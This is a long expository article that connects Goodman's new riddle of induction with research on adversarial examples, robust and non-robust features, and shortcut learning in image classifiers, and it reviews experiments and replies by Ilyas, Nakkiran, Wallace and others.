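# Imperceptible features and shortcuts in image classifiers, and the problem of which patterns can be projected

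## Goodman's riddle of induction and how an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a label, such as "panda" or "cow", to a photograph. Since the early 2010s, engineers have mostly built classifiers as deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. The network learns from examples, not from a written description of what a panda looks like. It labels new photographs well, but part of its accuracy comes from patterns that no person would have chosen. Some of these patterns are invisible to people, while others are visible but have little to do with the label, such as the pasture around a cow.

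Whether to rely on such patterns in new cases is a version of an older philosophical question about which regularities in past observations support predictions. Nelson Goodman gave that question its modern form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using an invented color word. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argued that machine learning researchers now face Goodman's problem too.

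### Green, grue and bleen

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. In the eighteenth century, David Hume pointed out that no rule of logic guarantees the conclusions of such reasoning. He thought people draw them out of habit. Goodman accepted this, but he saw that any set of observations contains endlessly many regularities, that people form habits about only a few of them, and that Hume had not explained what distinguishes those few.

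Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined so far is green. Each one seems to count as evidence for "all emeralds are green". Now let t be some future date, and define "grue" as a new predicate (a word or phrase that is true of some things and false of others). "Grue" is true of things examined before t if they are green, and of all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and was examined before t, so it is also grue. These emeralds therefore fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as they fit "all emeralds are green". But an emerald first examined after t will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

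Goodman's definition of grue depends on when someone examines an object, so a stone doesn't have to change color to be grue. A grue emerald first examined after time t may always have been blue. Readers often think the color has to change, and Buckner's shorthand, "green before time t or blue after time t", makes this misreading easy.

The choice of blue is arbitrary too. If we replace it with red, the same drawer of green emeralds fits the prediction that the next one will be red. If every instance of a generalization supported it, any evidence would support any prediction. Goodman called a predicate projectible when its observed instances support predictions about unobserved cases. "Green" is projectible and "grue" is not. As Buckner remarks, this only names the solution, because nobody can use the word to sort predicates without an independent account of projectibility.

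### Why the date in the definition does not settle it

Most people's first reaction is that grue cheats. Its definition mentions a date and stitches two colors together, and a respectable predicate does neither. Goodman's reply needs one more invented word. "Bleen" is true of things examined before t if they are blue, and of all other things if they are green. Write $E$ for "examined before t". Then

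$$\text{grue} = (E \text{ and green}) \text{ or } (\text{not } E \text{ and blue})$$

$$\text{green} = (E \text{ and grue}) \text{ or } (\text{not } E \text{ and bleen})$$

The second line follows from the two definitions, because the green things are the grue ones before t and the bleen ones otherwise. It has the same form as the first. To someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" would seem the composite term, with a date in its definition. So whether a predicate mentions a time depends on the vocabulary one starts from, and the objection was supposed to justify that choice of vocabulary.

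An appeal to simplicity meets the same difficulty. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, notes that any theory can be written as Ξ = 0 if the symbol Ξ stands for everything the theory assumes. Judged by its hypotheses, the theory is then as simple as a theory can be, whatever it claims. Scorzato proposes counting complexity only in terms of directly measurable quantities, those for which a measurement gives a central value with an unbroken error bar around it. Rewriting a theory as Ξ = 0 changes nothing logically, but it does not in general preserve such error bars. This is one of many proposals, and Scorzato himself says that no solution has wide acceptance seventy years after Goodman's book.

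Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher, looked instead at how one checks. A person can tell that a stone is green by looking at it. To tell that it is grue, the person must also know whether t has passed. That seems to me^

 a better reply than the complaint about definitions, because it turns on what an observer has to find out and not on which words come first. It does take a particular observer for granted, though, one whose eyes respond to green.

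### Entrenchment, and the third sons

Goodman's own answer relies on how predicates have been used in the past. People have made many predictions with "green", and with other words true of exactly the same things, but none with "grue". He called this record a predicate's entrenchment. When two generalizations both fit the evidence but conflict about the remaining cases, he held that we should reject the one whose predicate is much less entrenched.

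Goodman's entrenchment rule gives the right verdict on emeralds, but it would also justify a community that had always spoken of grue in expecting blue emeralds after t. Buckner calls the conclusion somewhat pessimistic because, for all anyone knows, entrenchment reflects an accident of history. The rule also gives almost no initial support to a grouping that nobody has ever used under any name, however well it would predict, although a new word can inherit the entrenchment of an old one that is true of the same things.

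Before introducing the emeralds, Goodman drew a related distinction with simpler examples. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a certain room is a third son does not make it more credible that the other men there are third sons. He called the copper generalization lawlike and the one about the men accidental. Nothing connects being in the room with birth order. The problem isn't an odd predicate, since "third son" is an ordinary phrase with no hidden date. The generalization could still be true, and someone could establish it by asking every man present, but the earlier answers would give no reason to predict the next one, or to conclude anything about a man who could have entered the room but didn't.

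### Quine's sense of similarity

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, tried to explain why some predicates strike people as fit for induction. He began by connecting grue with a puzzle of Carl Hempel's. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, which is a non-black non-raven, ought to confirm that ravens are black. This seems absurd. Quine explained both puzzles by arguing that "raven", "black" and "green" are projectible, while "non-raven", "non-black" and "grue" are not, and that the projectible predicates are those that pick out kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a kind is natural if it matches a division found in nature itself, not one that people have drawn to suit their own purposes.

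Quine tied kinds to similarity. Two green emeralds strike people as more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if the green and blue stones are both grue. This sense of similarity is partly innate. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine presumes that natural selection produced it, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature. Creatures whose groupings led to good predictions tended to survive.

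This explanation has a gap. All the selection so far took place before t, and until then a creature that tracked grue would have fared as well as one that tracked green, so selection could not have favored either. Quine, however, was content to use biology, itself a product of induction, to explain why induction works as well as it does. He did not claim to answer a skeptic from outside science.

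Quine thought that people's innate sense of similarity changes as they grow up, and again as science develops its own standards, which move away from how things look. Color, for example, dominates human perception but matters little in much of physics. A mature science, Quine wrote in a line Buckner quotes, can "slough off the muddy old notion of kind or similarity piecemeal" and keep the predicates that its best-confirmed theories use. For classifiers, the important point is Buckner's conclusion that Quine gave a practical reason to trust predicates that come naturally to people, but no reason to think that other predicates fail to project.

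### How a classifier is trained

Which images a classifier groups together depends on its training. Engineers start with a large collection of photographs that people have labeled. The computer represents each photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, so a color picture 224 pixels on a side becomes 150,528 numbers. The network combines these numbers, layer after layer, using adjustable numbers called weights, and outputs a probability for each possible label.

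A formula called the loss then measures how far the probabilities are from the labels. For $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and weights $\theta$, the usual choice is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is zero if that probability is 1 for every image, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The training program works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times on small batches of images.

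A network's low loss on the training images is weak evidence that it will classify new images correctly, because a network with millions of weights can memorize the training images. Engineers therefore keep some labeled images out of training and measure the network's accuracy on those. This is called the held-out test, or the in-distribution test, because the images are kept out of training but come from the same source as the training images. A network that had only memorized its training images would do badly on this test.

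A feature here is a function from an image to a number that a classifier can use to predict the label. Training favors features that lower the loss. Suppose cows and camels are equally common in the training images, with 90% of cows on grass and 90% of camels on sand. A network that ignores the image and gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. A network that uses only the ground, and gives a probability of 0.9 to "cow" on grass and to "camel" on sand, has a loss of about 0.33 and will be about 90% accurate on held-out images from the same source.

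Nothing in that arithmetic depends on the feature being grass. A faint pattern spread across the whole image, too weak for any person to see, would lower the loss by the same amount if it went with the label equally often. The loss rewards any predictive feature, whether or not people recognize it. (Which of several predictive features a network ends up using depends also on its design and on the training procedure.)

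### A panda and a cow

The best-known picture in this field comes from Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. They took a photograph of a panda that a network labeled correctly and, in effect, ran the training step on the picture. They left the weights alone and worked out, for each pixel, which direction of change would raise the loss, then moved every pixel a tiny step that way:

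$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the step. People still see a panda in the new picture, but the network labeled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, as Buckner recounts. The added pattern alone looks like colored static, and the network labeled it a nematode with low confidence. An adversarial example is an image changed slightly, usually in a way people can't see, so that a classifier mislabels it. Goodfellow and his colleagues worried that networks like theirs had built "a Potemkin village", a front that holds up on ordinary photographs but has nothing behind it.

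The toy network that uses only the ground can fail on a picture nobody has tampered with. Shown a cow on a beach, it gives "cow" a probability of 0.1, for a loss of about 2.3, which is far worse than a coin toss. Its rule is a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails where the intended rule, here one about the animal, would still work.

Both networks could pass a held-out test. The images in such a test come from the same source as the training images, just as every emerald on record was observed before t, so a good score cannot by itself show that a rule will hold anywhere else. People can see the grass in the cow example and say that it isn't part of what "cow" means, but they cannot see what changed in the panda image, so their sense of similarity, which Quine thought a reasonable place to start, doesn't help them there. This leaves open which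 of the features a network learns we may project to new cases, and how anyone could tell.

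## The case that imperceptible features are real regularities

Early explanations of adversarial examples mostly treated them as malfunctions. The network might have fitted accidental patterns in its training images, or any boundary between classes might have to pass close to most images in a space with thousands of dimensions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label in new photographs as well as in the training set, and that networks learn these patterns because doing so lowers the loss. On this account, an attacker who gets a network to label a panda "gibbon" has added a little of a pattern that normally accompanies gibbons.

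If that is right, the invisible patterns have at least one thing in common with "green": they are projectible.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for a problem with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. They write a feature as a function $f$ of an image $x$, shifted and scaled so that it averages zero over all images from the source and has a variance of 1. For a positive number $\rho$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if

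$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over images from the source. If $f$ tends to be positive when the label is $+1$ and negative when it is $-1$, the product tends to be positive, and so does its average.

Now let an attacker add a change $\delta$ to each image, choosing from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$ whatever hurts the feature most. The feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for a positive $\gamma$, if

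$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition with some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second even at $\gamma = 0$. The attacker's worst permitted changes therefore make it point, on average, toward the wrong label.

The set of permitted changes appears only in the second formula. Researchers choose this set, and they usually limit it to changes too small for people to notice. Usefulness therefore depends only on the images and labels, while robustness also depends on which changes people consider irrelevant. This is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric phenomenon".

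Ordinary training takes account of usefulness alone. Adversarial training replaces each training image with the permitted version that gives the highest loss, and then adjusts the weights to lower that loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\,\right]$$

During adversarial training, a network that relies on a non-robust feature has a higher loss, because the attacker can alter the feature to indicate the wrong label. Training therefore reduces the network's reliance on it, even if the feature would have helped classify ordinary photographs.

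### A pattern that no pixel shows

A toy problem, in the style of one that Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues had studied earlier, makes it easier to see how a pattern can be both invisible and reliable. Imagine gray images of 10,000 pixels. Each pixel contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus a tiny shift toward the label:

$$x_i = 0.02\,y + \text{noise}_i$$

Guessing the label from the sign of one pixel is right 50.8% of the time, barely better than chance. But the noise in different pixels is independent, so averaging the pixels cancels most of it. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$ and is centered at 0.02 on the side of the correct label, two standard deviations from zero. Its sign gives the right label about 97.7% of the time.

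Next, an attacker moves every pixel by 0.04 against the label, which is one twenty-fifth of the noise in a pixel. No one looking at the image would notice. The average is now 0.02 on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to about 2.3%. The rescaled average's usefulness, as defined, falls from about 0.89 to about −0.89.

Suppose the image also has one bright, visible pixel that equals $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label 90% of the time. The attacker can move it from 1 to 0.96, but can't change its sign. A person would use the bright pixel and be right 90% of the time under any attack of this size. A network trained in the ordinary way would rely mainly on the average, do better than the person on untouched images, and fail almost completely on attacked ones.

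The shift of 0.02 is a real regularity. Someone who measured just one pixel in 10,000 labeled images could detect it as reliably as the average of 10,000 pixels detects the label of a single image. People can't see it because the shift in each pixel is too small. But the toy problem has this pattern because its designer put it there, and experiments are needed to find out whether photographs of frogs and trucks contain anything similar.

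### Filtering the training images

One way to test whether the suspected imperceptible features are real regularities is to remove them and see what changes. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, such as cat, deer and truck. Nobody has a list of the features to delete, so the researchers used a trained network as a filter.

They first trained a network adversarially, so that it relied mostly on robust features. They treated the values in its second-to-last layer, from which it computes its answer, as the network's features. Then, for each training image, say a photograph of a frog, they picked another photograph at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps until the network's features had nearly the same values as for the frog. They labeled the result "frog". Since the starting photograph was chosen at random,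 any feature that the network ignored should no longer correlate with the label. They called the new collection a "robustified" training set.

Finally, they trained a new network on this set without attacking it during training, and tested it on the unfiltered test photographs. As a control, they repeated the whole procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network labeled correctly, first untouched and then under attack. The size of an attack, $\varepsilon$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. An attack of size 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 256 brightness levels.

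| Training | Untouched | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The first and third rows use the same kind of training on different images, and accuracy under the weaker attack rises from 4.5% to 48.2%. The images must therefore contribute to the vulnerability. Replying to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) use this result against any claim that a standard part of training makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data.

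However, ordinary training on the robustified set gives much less protection than adversarial training, and the gap widens under stronger attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and measured accuracy against attacks of up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Adversarial training gave 61.6%, and ordinary training on the robustified set gave 2.0%. These attacks are stronger than those in the table, since a change of 8/255 to every number has a total size of about 1.7, more than three times the largest attack there, but a model with 2.0% accuracy is still hardly robust. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the robustified images still contain non-robust features, so the claim that the procedure effectively removes them is too strong.

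The images in the control set mostly looked like the random photographs they started from, so a picture of a truck might have the label "frog". The labels seem arbitrary to a person, yet a network trained on this set labeled 87.7% of the ordinary test photographs correctly.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues then ran a more direct version of this experiment. For each training image, they chose a wrong label as a target and found a small perturbation (of size at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10) that made an ordinary trained network give that label. They then paired the perturbed image with the target label in a new training set. A person looking through this set sees clear photographs with unrelated labels. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on the original test photographs with their correct labels.

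In one version they chose the target at random for each image. In another they always used the next class on the list, so cats became "deer" and deer became "dog". They also ran both versions with a maximum perturbation of 3 on restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
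|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. A network trained without any correctly labeled cats could identify cats in new photographs, and apparently it could have learned to do so only from the perturbations in its training images.

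If perturbations only exploited accidents of one training set, the second network should have done no better than guessing on new photographs. The first network would have relied on a feature that matched the labels in its own training images by chance but was useless elsewhere. Attacks on that network would have changed this feature, and the second network would have learned to rely on it too. Engstrom and colleagues call this "World 1". They contrast it with "World 2", where attacks manipulate features that really help with new photographs. They do not deny that World 1 attacks exist, only that all attacks are of this kind.

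The features in the perturbations carried over to photographs that neither network had trained on, so they are not accidental in the way that a World 1 feature or Goodman's generalization about third sons is. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with slightly different photographs, in case years of reuse had tuned everyone's methods to the old test set. The random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network 44%.

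### Leakage, and why the fixed targets matter

The perturbations might contain traces of ordinary visible features that are too faint for people to see but strong enough for a classifier to learn from. Goh (2019) tested this for both training sets in *Robust Feature Leakage*, part of a discussion of the original paper by several researchers in the online journal *Distill*.

The published reply to Goh includes an example of how a leak can occur. In it, a clearly visible feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by at most 0.1. The target labels are random, so half the cats are labeled "cat" and half "dog", and the feature at first has no correlation with the assigned label. The attacker then nudges each image toward its assigned label, which raises the average product of feature and label from 0 to 0.1. This correlation is small, but nothing visible contradicts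 it, and a network that learns to use the feature can then rely on it to separate cats from dogs perfectly in unaltered photographs.

Goh measured how much could leak in this way. He took ten provably robust features from a simple linear classifier for CIFAR-10 and trained a new linear classifier on the random-target set using only those. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the test photographs. He considered this a weak lower bound, since more complicated robust features might leak more. He compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure is for restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total in the original paper is 63.3%, so the possible leak is a larger share of the total. A control in the original paper also suggests leakage. When Ilyas and colleagues made a random-target set with an adversarially trained network, which perturbations of this size rarely fool, a second network trained on that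 set still reached 25.2%.

With fixed targets, leakage cannot help. Suppose the rule labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat". The visible feature strongly predicts the assigned label, but in reverse, with an average product of −1. The attacker's nudge changes this to −0.9. A network that learns from the visible feature will therefore call cats "dog" on the test, because leakage only slightly weakens the reversed correlation. When Goh trained his robust-feature classifier on the fixed-target set, it scored 6.8%, which is below chance. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy from training on this set.

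The 43.7% is better evidence than the 63.3%, although it is lower, because the network reached it when every visible cue in the training set pointed to a wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues also scored the same network against the shifted labels, counting "deer" as correct for a cat, and it got only 16.2%. It had followed the invisible pattern considerably more often than the visible one. When they built the fixed-target set with an adversarially trained network instead, a new network trained on that set scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Without a strong non-robust signal in the images, it learned what a person would have learned from them.

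The fixed-target result also addresses a weakness in the definitions. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) raises the possibility that a feature could count as "useful and non-robust" when it is only a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. If networks relied on such mixtures, the attack would flip only the useless part, and the new network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label and fail on the test.

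### Is the second network copying the first?

Every perturbation in these sets comes from a network that had already learned the correct labels. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that this explains the results because the second network, the student, partly recovers what the first network, the teacher, learned. Engineers call this distillation when it is done deliberately.

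He showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images haven't been perturbed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 just until it labeled about 63% of test images correctly, had it relabel the 50,000 training photographs, and removed the ones it got right. A new network, trained only on the 18,768 mislabeled but otherwise unaltered photographs, reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. He also trained a network to read handwritten digits and had it label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing with those labels, read digits with 91.04% accuracy.

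Wallace's smallest example is perhaps the most worrying for the real-regularity view. He scattered 32 points in a square and labeled them at random, so there was no pattern to learn. A small network memorized all 32. He made adversarial examples against it and trained a second network on those examples with their wrong labels. The second network gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels. A second network can therefore recover part of the first network's rule even when that rule describes nothing beyond the first network's training data.

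In reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept much of the description. Their results hold when the student has a different design from the teacher, so the student cannot be copying the teacher's weights. It must be learning the teacher's features, which they say is their hypothesis. If those features were useless on new photographs, a student that learned them would be useless too. They explain Wallace's relabeled photographs similarly. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and call a horse on grass a frog. The student then learns to associate green with "frog", which is often correct.

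This seems a good answer to the 32 points, because Wallace tested his student on the same points that the teacher had memorized. Ilyas and colleagues tested theirs on photographs that the teacher had never trained on, where memorized accidents don't help. The labels also come from different sources. In Wallace's sets, the teacher assigned the labels, which reflected visible things such as green backgrounds. In the fixed-target set, a mechanical rule assigned them and the teacher contributed only the perturbations, so whatever the student learned about real cats must have come from the perturbations.

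But the reply does concede that the teacher selects which patterns go into the perturbations. The experiment is therefore evidence about patterns that a trained network had already picked out, not a neutral survey of what photographs contain. A student succeeds when the teacher's features are predictive and the student can learn them, and the second condition concerns networks rather than photographs.

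### Replications and proofs

Crawford and colleagues reproduced the basic finding in 2026 for both random and fixed targets, with test accuracy well above chance in each case. A group at the University of Tokyo and Chiba University had already proposed a theory, in two papers, of why networks can learn from mislabeled adversarial examples. The group reports that networks trained only on such examples reached 92% accuracy on handwritten digits, 54% on pictures of clothing and 77% on CIFAR-10.

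Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first proof, for networks with a single hidden layer and two labels. They assume that the training images, treated as long lists of numbers, are nearly at right angles to one another, which is common when the lists are very long. The trained network then divides the two classes with a flat boundary, and the most effective small change points in the same direction for every image. This direction is a weighted sum of all the training images, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. It looks like noise to a person but summarizes the difference between the classes.

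A simplified calculation shows how a student can extract it. Let $t_n$ be the target label of image $n$, either $+1$ or $-1$. The perturbed image is $x_n + \varepsilon\, t_n v$. The student's own boundary also depends on a sum of its training images, each multiplied by its label, and since $t_n^2 = 1$,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} t_n\,(x_n + \varepsilon\, t_n v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} t_n x_n + N\varepsilon\, v$$

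The first sum on the right comes from the visible contents of the photographs. With random targets, its terms have random signs and largely cancel, so it grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$. The second term grows as $N$ because the perturbations, though tiny, all contribute in the same direction. This is the same averaging that made 10,000 faint pixels reliable, applied across images instead of pixels.

Kumano and colleagues also add the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs. A student trained on the result can still classify natural images. Using noise rules out the possibility that the student learned from objects already in the photographs, such as a horse in the background of a frog photograph with the target "horse".

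Their first proof requires unlimited training time and perturbations that they later described as unrealistically small. In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) dropped both requirements and allowed any distribution of images. But they assume a very wide network, with a width that grows at least as the square of the number of inputs, so that each weight barely changes during training. They prove that the student and teacher give a new image the same label if the image lies far enough from certain boundaries and two functions computed from the training data agree on it.

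These theorems prove that the student agrees with the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right, which is the kind of agreement Wallace described. We know from testing, not from the theorems, that the teacher is usually right about new photographs. Kumano and colleagues also state that they do not consider whether the features in the perturbations are robust or non-robust. The main theorem in their first paper uses random targets. For flipped labels, the two-class counterpart of the fixed-target set, they need the additional assumption that ordinary networks concentrate on non-robust features. The theory therefore gives the least complete explanation of the fixed-target experiment, which is the strongest one.

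### Two measures of distance

It remains to explain why a reliable feature should be so fragile. Ilyas and colleagues answer with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Images of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, centered at $\mu$ for one label and $-\mu$ for the other, and both clouds have the same shape, described by a matrix $\Sigma$. The best classifier computes

$$\text{sign}\left(x^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \mu\right)$$

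The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the classifier most sensitive in directions where the images vary least.

Suppose that an image consists of two numbers. Depending on the label, the first is centered at $\pm 1$ with a standard deviation of 1, and the second at $\pm 0.02$ with a standard deviation of 0.01. The second number varies so little that it predicts the label better, and the best classifier gives it 200 times the weight of the first. Using both, the classifier is right 98.7% of the time. Moving the second number by 0.04 against the label reduces accuracy to 9%. This shift is very small in absolute terms, but it is four standard deviations of how much images vary in that direction.

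The model involves two measures of distance. One treats all directions alike and resembles the one researchers use to decide that a perturbation is too small to matter. The other comes from the data. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total amount of variation, the added loss from an attack is smallest when the images vary equally in every direction, so that the two measures match. In this model, adversarial training keeps the centers of the clouds fixed but changes the shape the classifier assumes they have, blending $\Sigma$ with a cloud that is equally wide in all directions. In the two-number example, even a modest amount of blending makes the second number seem much noisier than it is. Its weight can then fall below that of the first, and the classifier becomes harder to fool because it relies less on its best evidence.

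(The 10,000-pixel example works differently. There the noise is the same in every direction, and a change of 0.04 to every pixel adds up to the full distance between the centers of the two classes. It looks small because people judge it pixel by pixel, against the noise.)

Gaussian clouds of this kind are very different from photographs, and *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) warns against assuming that results about them carry over. With Gaussian data, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy after training on data that an arbitrarily strong attacker has perturbed, even when almost all of the labels are wrong. This does not happen with CIFAR-10. The two-distance model is therefore best taken as an explanation of how useful features could be fragile. The evidence that photographs contain such features comes from the relabeled training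 sets.

### Why the same attack fools different networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different design and different training images. This is much easier to explain if both networks have learned the same faint patterns from similar photographs than if each has its own defects, because changing a shared pattern affects both. Ilyas and colleagues count this transfer between networks as evidence for their view.

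They tested the idea by training networks of five different designs on a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from this set, as measured on the original test photographs, were also the ones that, after ordinary training, were fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, presented adversarial examples that neither transfer to other networks nor teach a new network anything general. Engstrom and colleagues report that these fit the same trend.

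The trend is based on only five designs and has more than one possible explanation. Designs that resemble a ResNet-50 might both learn more easily from its perturbations and share more of its weaknesses, whatever the source of those weaknesses. Engstrom and colleagues allow for this explanation. They say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples come purely from the dataset, and they accept that only certain kinds of network might be able to learn the predictive features behind those examples.

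## The case that they depend on the model and its training

A pattern that only certain networks can learn depends partly on those networks. Some adversarial examples depend even more on the network, because they exploit a weakness that a second network of the same design, trained on the same photographs, does not have. Nakkiran built examples of this kind.

### Attacks that fool one network only

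Nakkiran trained one CIFAR-10 network to attack and ten more of the same design, each starting from different random weights. He then required each adversarial example to fool the attacked network while the other ten still labeled it correctly. If $f$ is the attacked network, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$ are the others, $y$ is the true label and $t$ the chosen wrong one, the attack looks for a permitted image $x'$ that minimizes

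$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

The second term penalizes any change that would push networks in general toward predicting $t$. For example, airplanes usually appear against the sky, so an ordinary attack that gets a dog classified as an airplane may make the picture slightly bluer. That change would tend to fool the other ten networks as well, so Nakkiran's attack avoids it.

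With changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range, 98.6% of his attacks fooled the network they were made for, but only 0.8% fooled a newly trained network outside the ten. For ordinary attacks of the same size, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which every perturbed image carries the label of the next class. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples labeled 23.7% of the test photographs correctly. One trained on the non-transferring examples labeled only 2.5% correctly and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time. It had learned nothing about real photographs from the perturbations, so it learned from the visible contents of the images, as a person would have.

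Crawford and colleagues got the same result. Training on their non-transferring examples gave 7.8% test accuracy with fixed targets and 11.3% with random ones, where guessing gives 10%. Training on ordinary adversarial examples gave 33.4% and 62.0%.

Nakkiran also described a problem in which, he argued, the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image is a black or white square with a little noise in every pixel. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a sensible rule for telling them apart still works after any change smaller than 0.9 per pixel. But 10% of the labels are wrong. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped after one pass through the training images, the network was robust. To label one black square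 "white" and nearly identical squares "black", a network must change its output sharply over a tiny distance, which makes it easy to fool. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the dataset still contributes, since networks stay robust on this problem without the wrong labels or overfitting. That is true, but the wrong labels are labelling errors, and the weakness doesn't correspond to any property of the black and white squares.

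His more fundamental objection is to the definition of a non-robust feature. Suppose $f$ is a useful robust feature, and $f'$ equals $f$ on every image the source can produce and $-f$ on every other image. On real photographs the two are equally useful. But a tiny change can usually turn a photograph into an image that no camera would produce, and on that image $f'$ indicates the wrong label. So $f'$ is useful and non-robust, and one can construct something like it for almost any problem. (Goodman built "grue" in much the same way, to agree with "green" on every emerald examined so far.) The existence of a feature that meets the formal definition therefore doesn't show that photographs contain anything special. Whether a network relies on $f$ or $f'$ depends on how it learns.

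### Telling bugs from features

Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack to get his examples, so his results don't show how often ordinary attacks exploit the same kind of weakness. Crawford and colleagues define an adversarial bug as an adversarial example that neither adds nor removes a predictive feature of the data, and they propose a way to recognize one.

They train four more networks with the same design and training procedure as the attacked network but different random starting weights, and average the probabilities that the four give to each label. Call this average $\tilde f$. They compute it for the original photograph $x$ and for the adversarial version $x'$, and measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are with a standard quantity, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the sets are identical. Since confident networks produce larger distances than hesitant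 ones, they divide by the average distance between ordinary photographs of the two classes involved:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between ordinary images labeled } y \text{ and } t}$$

Suppose an attack makes a network label a cat as a dog. A score near 1 means that the other networks respond to the change about as strongly as they would to replacing the cat with a real dog. A score near 0 means that they barely respond, so the attack exploited something peculiar to the network it was made for. For example, if there are only two labels and the four networks are typically 90% confident, a fall in their confidence from 90% to 85% scores about 0.09.

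The networks had trained on photographs that were randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and shifted in color, which teaches a network to rely on features that survive such changes. An adversarial example that uses those features should therefore keep its wrong label when it is altered in the same ways. Crawford and colleagues altered ordinary adversarial examples, and 95.1% kept the wrong label. Of the examples made with Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. Most of these non-transferring attacks thus depended on an exact arrangement of pixels that a slight rotation or crop destroys.

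For CIFAR-10 networks, the next table gives the percentage of successful attacks that score below 0.10. Dashes mark attack sizes that Crawford and colleagues did not report for that kind of training.

| Largest change to any number | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
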